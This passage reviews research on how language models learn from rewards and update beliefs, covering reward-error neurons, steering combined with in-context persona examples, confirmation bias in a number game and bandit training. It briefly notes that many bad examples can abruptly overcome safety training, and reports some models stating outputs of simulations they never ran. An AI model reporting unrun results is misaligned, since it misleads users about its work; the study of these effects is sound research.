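*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "dopamine neurons", named after the brain cells linked to reward prediction errors in animals. The researchers had a model write out solutions to problems. After each paragraph, they estimated the model's chance of success by having it finish the solution several times from that point. The neurons tracked unexpected changes in this chance, so they follow the model's progress on its own solution. This differs from learning from a list of past rewards.

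*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found a feature in the second layer of Llama 3.1 70B that had a correlation of 0.73 with uncertainty while the model explored combinations of elements in a game. Removing the feature made most of the model's answers invalid, so this experiment can't show what the feature contributes to learning.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) examines verb bias, the tendency of a verb to appear in one sentence structure rather than another. The researchers extracted steering vectors, which change a network's output when added to its internal activity. Editing the part of a vector that represented verb bias changed which structures the model preferred. The vectors also contained error signals that could have driven in-context learning, but the model's later output did not depend on them. A signal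 that correlates with prediction errors is therefore weak evidence of a learning rule unless removing it also changes behaviour.

Other researchers looked at attention. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Qwen3-32B received its earlier attempts at a creative writing task, each with a reward of 1 or 10. Many attention heads attended more to the high-reward attempts, while others attended more to the low-reward ones. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies heads whose attention depends mainly on scores, and reports that altering them changes how strongly the scores influence the output. Such heads could let a model learn from rewards without a prediction error, by giving more weight to what it copies from successful attempts.

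### Relative value in the last layer of Gemma-7B

Adding a line that compared the two payoffs had made slot-machine choices more biased toward relative value. Hayes and colleagues also looked for this change inside Gemma-7B. They ran the eight-machine transfer test 100 times, with 28 choices per run, and recorded the activations of the 3,072 units in the last hidden layer at the final word of each prompt.

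They fitted a regression for every unit, using the difference between the machines' average payoffs and the difference between their relative values as predictors. For example, if an 18-dollar machine that was the better of its pair is compared with a 27-dollar machine that was the worse of its pair, the difference in average payoff is −9 dollars, or −0.43 on a scale covering the full range of average payoffs, and the difference in relative value is +1. The table shows how many units tracked each quantity at a very strict significance threshold.

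| Quantity tracked | Neutral prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value only | 16% | 0% |
| Relative value only | 0.4% | 70% |
| Both | 3% | 2% |
| Neither | 81% | 28% |

The comparison line changed the network's activity as well as its answers. But the last hidden layer comes just before the output, so these units may reflect the model's upcoming choice rather than the values used to make it. With the comparisons, Gemma usually chose the machine with the higher relative value, so a unit that signalled "choose the first machine listed" would also track relative value. Hayes and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and they did not test whether altering the units changes the model's choices. Recordings from earlier layers could show whether information about relative value appears before the choice is determined.

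### One formula for examples and steering

Bigelow and colleagues tested the view that in-context learning is inference about concepts by combining examples in the prompt with steering vectors. They computed each vector by averaging the activity for two contrasting sets of text and subtracting one average from the other. In their theory, examples in the prompt supply evidence for a concept, while steering changes its prior probability. Both effects add up in the log-odds:

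log [p / (1 − p)] = a · m + b + k · Nˢ

Here p is the model's belief in the concept, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of steering. The fitted constants are b (the starting log-odds), a (the effect of steering), and k and s (which describe the evidence from the examples). If s were 1, every example would add the same amount, but the researchers used a value below 1, so later examples add less than earlier ones.

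The main data came from Llama-3.1-8B and five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each persona, the model answered yes or no to whether it would say a given statement, after a prompt containing up to 128 earlier in-character answers. Bigelow and colleagues took the probability of the in-character answer as p. They fitted the formula to the results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others. The correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.98.

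The formula also gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a · m + b) / k]^(1/s)

These predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed crossover points. To show why the change can be abrupt, the table gives the probability of an in-character answer for the invented values b = −8, k = 2 and s = 0.5.

| Examples | Steered away (a · m = −2) | No steering | Steered towards (a · m = +2) |
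|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The first four examples have almost no visible effect, although they halve the distance to the crossover in log-odds. Steering towards the persona adds 10 percentage points with four examples and 38 points with 16. A small change near the crossover can therefore greatly change the model's behaviour, which may help explain why long lists of bad examples can suddenly overcome a model's safety training.

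The close fit is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than the correlation suggests. A language model always uses this same S-shaped function to turn the scores of two possible words into probabilities, so any process that steadily raised one score would produce a similar curve. The formula also fits averages better than individual responses. Since every persona example pointed the same way, the data can't show whether the model weighs favourable and contrary evidence equally. Mixing the two kinds of example in one prompt would test this.

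The assumption that steering adds a fixed amount doesn't always hold either. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a steering direction that made a model treat statements as factual when the prompt was otherwise empty. After a conversation about chakras, the same direction made it treat them as non-factual. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and that the formula broke down when they steered too strongly.

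### When one error reverses every answer

Suddenly reversing a task's rules can help distinguish task inference from gradual error correction. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, June 2026) used a hidden-context task with four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq". The correct answer for each word was "left" or "right", and each change of context reversed the answers for all four. A learner that kept a separate value for each word would need to relearn every one, while a learner that inferred the change could correct all four after a single error.

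Both patterns appeared in the same task. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy was above chance on the trial right after the first error. Only sessions with a quick recovery could qualify, so this rule guarantees part of the behavioural contrast. The measurements inside the open-weight Llama and Qwen models are more informative because the sorting did not use them.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the two contexts apart from the network's activity on one pair of words, then tested it on another pair. It was right 85 per cent of the time in sessions with inference and 75 per cent of the time in sessions without it. The words themselves could be told apart with about 99 per cent accuracy in both. The sessions therefore differed mainly in whether the network represented the context in a form that carried over between words, and this difference was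 clearest in the higher layers.

Two training experiments suggest that this form of representation matters. Base models showed inference in 16.2 per cent of sessions. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised this to 76.1 per cent. Training that only made the representations more regular, by aligning the direction of change between contexts across conditions, raised it to 43.2 per cent. Regularizing the higher layers improved accuracy by 21 percentage points, while regularizing the lower layers alone improved it by about 5 points, which was not significant.

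The second kind of training still supplied information about the task, because the researchers had to know the hidden context to align the representations. It also changed the weights, so it shows what can help a model infer a switch, but not how an unmodified model infers one. Gradual recovery in the remaining sessions fits an error-driven rule, but it would also fit slow inference by a model that assigned a low probability to a switch.

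### Disabling or swapping error signals

Schubert and colleagues proposed two interventions to test whether error signals cause the optimism bias. In one, researchers would disable the neurons that encode negative prediction errors. If the model uses these neurons to learn from losses, its optimism bias should grow. In the other, they would swap activity between the neurons that encode positive errors and those that encode negative ones, which should turn the optimism bias into a pessimism bias.

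No one appears to have published either experiment, although most of the tools exist. The four Llama-2 versions that showed the asymmetry have public weights, and sparse autoencoders can find error-related features. Researchers would first need to find separate features for positive and negative errors, which the model might not have. They could also target the heads in Qwen3-32B that attend more to low-reward attempts.

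Perseveration can distort fitted learning rates, so the model's stated estimates of each machine's chance of paying would measure the effect better. If neither intervention changed how these estimates responded to wins and losses, copying or another process without error signals would become a more likely explanation.

### A signal for who made the choice

The difference between the model's own plays and someone else's could also have an internal cause. The closest test so far is in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), where valence means how good or bad something is. The researchers steered a model's activity towards good or bad valence during descriptions of visits to different zones, then had it choose a zone. Its choice followed the valence attached to the zone, largely regardless of whose visit they had steered. They note that nobody yet knows whether a language model has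 a valence signal that applies only to itself.

This result doesn't support the idea that ownership changes how a model learns, but it doesn't contradict the casino result either, because the model could end up with the same preference after either visitor's experience and still learn at different rates from good and bad outcomes. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) extracts a steering direction for confirmation bias, but that bias comes from slanted wording in a question, and the task involves no choices or rewards.

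A direct test would show an open-weight model the same wins and losses twice, once after "you played" and once after "someone else played", and compare the error features after each result. If ownership causes the asymmetry, these features should respond less to losses after "you played", and removing that difference should make the model learn more equally from wins and losses.

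## Belief updating in longer tasks

The casino prompts offered a few machines and reported each result in a line of text. A model that plans experiments or searches documents works through many steps and decides what to look at next, so its beliefs depend on both which evidence it gathers and how it weighs that evidence.

### Planning experiments in biochemistry

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets from biochemistry and materials science. In one dataset, the model had to find the conditions that gave the highest yield for a chemical reaction. It chose from 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the metal catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, a total of 1,728 possible experiments. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed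 five experiments, and the researchers looked up the results and added them to the prompt.

The researchers also varied how much the model could draw on its knowledge of chemistry. One version of the prompt gave the real names of the ingredients, another replaced them with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept their chemical properties, and the last removed the chemistry and presented the options as things like cars, trees and animals.

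A belief in this study is the probability that an option, such as a particular ligand, belongs to the best combination. The researchers estimated it in two ways. They had GPT-5-mini read the model's written reasoning and assign a probability to every option. They also calculated how often each option appeared in the proposed batch, smoothing the frequencies so that an absent option did not get a probability of zero. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76. In 35 per cent of batches, an option that GPT-5-mini rated most probable was missing from the batch, which suggests that the agreement did not come simply from GPT-5-mini copying the final proposals.

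### Two tests for beliefs that move too far

Both tests rely on the martingale property, which says that a rational learner can't predict the direction of its next update. One is the Martingale score, which He and colleagues had used on written reasoning. Its slope is positive when a model becomes more attached to whatever it favoured and negative when it tends to abandon it. The other test compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose:

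excess movement = Σ (b′ − b)² − (u − u′), where u = 1 − Σ b²

In this formula, b and b′ are the belief in an option before and after the new results, u and u′ are the uncertainty before and after, and the sums run over the options. Suppose a model gives ligand A a probability of 0.7 and ligand B 0.3, then changes to 0.4 and 0.6 after one round. The movement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Uncertainty rises from 0.42 to 0.48, a reduction of −0.06, so the excess is 0.18 − (−0.06) = 0.24. A Bayesian would sometimes make such a change too, but its excess would average zero over many rounds.

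The formula simplifies to −2 · Σ b · (b′ − b), which is positive when belief shifts away from the options the model favoured. The same shift makes the Martingale slope negative. The two tests therefore measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Noisy readings of belief push the slope below zero, which can make a rational learner look as if it overreacts. Akke and colleagues corrected for this. For a simulated Bayesian learner with noisy readings, the slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after it, indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that errors in one round are unrelated to errors in the next.

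After the correction, all five models still overreacted to new data under every version of the prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as far in the first update as in later ones. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models overwrote most of their prior beliefs in the first update rather than being stuck on them.

The size of the first step is weak evidence for this, since a Bayesian also learns most from its first results. The excess movement is better evidence, but it was similar when the prompt contained no chemistry and the model had little prior knowledge to overwrite. The estimates based on proposals can also mislead, because a model that deliberately tried different ligands in each round would appear to change its beliefs even if its opinion of the best ligand stayed the same.

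Some priors did persist. With the real names in the prompt, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos, a widely cited ligand, in 63 per cent of its selections, compared with 12 per cent when the chemistry was hidden. The best ligand, CgMe-PPh, rarely appears in the literature, and GPT-5.4 chose it in 6 per cent of selections with the real names and 49 per cent without them. A model that overreacts to data can still keep a mistaken belief, because it seldom runs the experiment that would correct that belief.

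Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's early updates were about the size that Bayes' rule prescribes, but its later ones were too small. The model played repeated two-player games in which it had to infer which of two known strategies its opponent was using, and the researchers read its belief from its internal activity. The prompt in these games stated how often each type of opponent would make each move, whereas the biochemistry prompts left the model to judge how much a result revealed. This may be one reason the two studies disagree, though they also used different models and measured belief differently.

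### Intending to explore

The models mentioned exploration in their written reasoning in 92 per cent of cases, but they mostly proposed experiments close to those already in the prompt. They avoided uncertain regions more than all but one of the statistical methods that Akke and colleagues compared them with. The exception was a method that only makes small changes to the best result so far.

Removing the list of past results significantly changed how novel the proposals were, but adding an instruction to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty did not. Without the list, the model learned about the results only through a statistical tool that ranked possible experiments. Its choices then favored uncertain experiments about as much as those of Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by drawing at random from its current beliefs. The researchers call the original problem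 "context-stickiness". The tool may explain part of the improvement, because a model that can't see the results has less reason to depart from the tool's ranking. Removing the list had no detectable effect on the quality of the experiments the model found.

### Tests that can only confirm a guess

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the search for evidence more directly. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and is told whether they fit. It then guesses again, and the cycle repeats for up to 45 rounds.

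For example, suppose the numbers are 12, −36 and −36, and the hidden rule is that all three are even. A model might guess that the last two numbers must be equal, then test 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both fit the hidden rule, so it keeps the wrong guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have disproved the guess, because those numbers fit the rule even though the last two differ.

The researchers measured confirmation bias as the number of tests that violated the model's current guess divided by the number that satisfied it. They ran eleven models on 80 games each, counting three Qwen3 models twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. The ratio was between 0.14 and 0.72, so every model ran more tests that satisfied its guess than tests that violated it. Extended reasoning helped the Qwen3 models find more rules but did not make their tests more balanced. With it, Qwen3-32B's share of games solved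 rose from 33 to 41 per cent, while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Two prompts from human psychology changed the search:

- Think-in-Opposites asks the model to pick a feature of the example and test numbers with the opposite feature.
- Dual-Goal calls numbers that fit the rule "DAX" and all others "MED", and asks for the rule behind each. A result that would have been a "no" becomes an example of MED.

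The reported rise in discovery from 42 to 56 per cent matches the average for the six models with extended reasoning. In the other five models, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 19 to 25 per cent, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13 per cent. Neither significantly changed the balance of tests.

Dual-Goal is strictly a change of framing, because the feedback contains the same information under either name. But it also makes the model write out a second rule, and Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much text per turn under it, so longer reasoning might explain its effect. That explanation is less likely for Think-in-Opposites, since QwQ-32B wrote less under that prompt and still improved from 50 to 59 per cent.

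Preferring tests that fit one's guess is sometimes reasonable because, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987, such a test can disprove a guess that is too broad. If the guess is "all odd" and the true rule is "all end in 1", then 3, 5, 7 fits the guess but gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this but say that their hidden rules were generally broad, which makes tests that fit the guess less useful.

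More balanced testing correlated with higher success across models and prompts, but didn't guarantee it. In a shorter version of the task, where the prompt listed the possible rules as equally likely, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79 per cent.

### Training that carried over to other tasks

The researchers then tried to preserve the effect without the prompt. They recorded tests that a model had proposed under Think-in-Opposites and trained a model to produce the same tests from the ordinary prompt. Qwen3-32B improved from 41 to 64 per cent when trained on its own tests. Qwen3-8B improved from 21 to 35 per cent when trained on its own tests, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 59 per cent when trained on the larger model's tests.

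They tested whether the training transferred to two other tasks. In the Blicket test, a model places objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on and by what rule. Training on the number game raised Qwen3-32B's success there from 57 to 77 per cent but barely helped Qwen3-8B (32 to 34 per cent). On difficult mathematics problems, where models had up to five further attempts after a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B gained more. It eventually solved 60 per cent of one set, up from 33, while Qwen3-32B's gain was not significant. The larger model had less room to improve in mathematics, but this doesn't explain why the smaller one gained so little on the Blicket test.

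### Seeking evidence and weighing it

Jhaveri and colleagues say that the bias they measured is in how models select evidence, whereas the learning rates fitted to Claude-1.2 describe how results change an estimate. A model might run only confirming tests but interpret each result correctly, or it might choose excellent tests and misjudge what the results imply.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) used two Bayesian benchmarks to help distinguish these problems, much as Guiomar and colleagues did in the button task. In one task from the 2026 paper, a model chose experiments to identify a fictional protein from eight candidates, and the prompt gave all the relevant probabilities. One benchmark updated on the results the model had collected, and the other also chose its own experiments.

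Without extended reasoning, models gave poor probabilities even for the results they had collected, and ended more than 30 percentage points behind the benchmark that made its own choices. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came close to the correct probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B also matched that benchmark. In a harder version where exact calculation was impossible, models that couldn't run code sometimes reported the output of simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a working simulation and came close to both benchmarks.

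A model can look at more contrary evidence without using it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave search agents a hypothesis before they looked at sources for and against it. When told to seek evidence against the leading hypothesis, a Qwen agent opened contrary sources 22.5 percentage points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. A GLM agent's accuracy rose by 30.1 points although it opened contrary sources only 1.5 points more often, so the instruction probably changed how it used what it read. A MiniMax agent opened them 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

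### Why better rewards came with less exploration

Developers can also train a model to make better choices in bandit tasks. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models on games with five machines, then tested them on games of up to 300 rounds, six times the training length. The prompt gave the number of plays and the average reward for each machine, and the model reasoned before choosing.

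For supervised training, the researchers used examples from a method called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which always plays the machine with the highest score:

score = average reward + C · √(ln t / n)

Here t is the round, n is the number of times that machine has been played, and C is a constant set to 0.5. The second term is a bonus for machines with few plays. The examples showed this calculation, so the model learned the steps as well as the choice.

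Reinforcement training rewarded the model's choices without showing it how to reason. Depending on the version, the reward was the machine's actual payout, a score for how good the chosen machine was on average, or a point for making the same choice as UCB. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 games. A "greedy" choice is one that picks the machine with the highest average so far.

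| Player | Average reward over 300 rounds | Greedy choices | Games with no return to the best machine after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 65% | 0 |
| Supervised on UCB | 1.05 | 96% | 4 |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 92% | 3 |
| Rewarded for good machines | 1.01 | 96% | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95% | 3 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 98% | 16 |

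The untrained model never permanently stopped playing the best machine, but it kept playing worse ones long after it had enough evidence against them. All four kinds of training reduced these unnecessary plays, which raised the average reward. However, in a few games the trained model stopped playing the best machine early and never returned to it. Those games are too few to rank the training methods reliably.

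UCB's behaviour helps to explain why imitating it made the model greedy. As the bonuses shrink, UCB increasingly plays the machine with the highest average, so a model rewarded for matching it can earn most of the points by doing the same. In 98 per cent of its written explanations, the model trained to imitate UCB used a changed formula, replacing ln t, where t is the round number, with ln(n + 1), where n is the number of times the machine has been played. For a machine played four times, the true bonus grows from 0.49 in round 50 to 0.60 in round 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. With the changed formula, the bonus stays at 0.32, and a machine that gave low rewards early on by bad luck may never be played again.

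Supervised training made the model copy UCB more faithfully, but after training only on payouts of 0 and 1, the model made systematic arithmetic errors when payouts were negative. The version trained by reinforcement learning, which was rewarded for matching UCB, handled such changes better.

### A loss ignored or an option unexplored

Choices alone are hard to interpret, as these greedy players show. Suppose a player has won 18 of 30 plays on Machine A and lost its only play on Machine B. Another loss on A lowers its average from 0.60 to 0.58. A greedy player stays with A because B's average is zero. UCB would switch to B, whose score of 0.93 is higher than A's 0.75. Both players weight wins and losses equally and differ only in how much they value exploring B. Fitting their choices with a model that has no exploration term could give the greedy player a misleadingly low learning rate for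 losses.

Chen and colleagues did not fit separate rates for wins and losses, and the results in their prompts were already averaged. The biochemistry tests also did not separate good results from bad ones, so neither study can show whether the asymmetry in Claude-1.2 also appears in longer tasks.

Choices can also be a poor guide to what a model has inferred. In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, the best reply to the belief represented in a model's internal activity would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play about 95 per cent of the time. Asking for probabilities avoids having to infer beliefs from choices, but each model still controls which results it sees, so different models may see different results. Giving every model the same fixed list of results would remove that difference.

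These experiments on longer tasks do not test agency framing either, because they did not vary who made otherwise identical choices. The search-agent study comes closest, since its starting hypothesis came from either the user or the model. But the user's and model's hypotheses also differed in content and correctness, and an agent might keep a user's hypothesis because it treats the user as a reliable source or because it is sycophantic.
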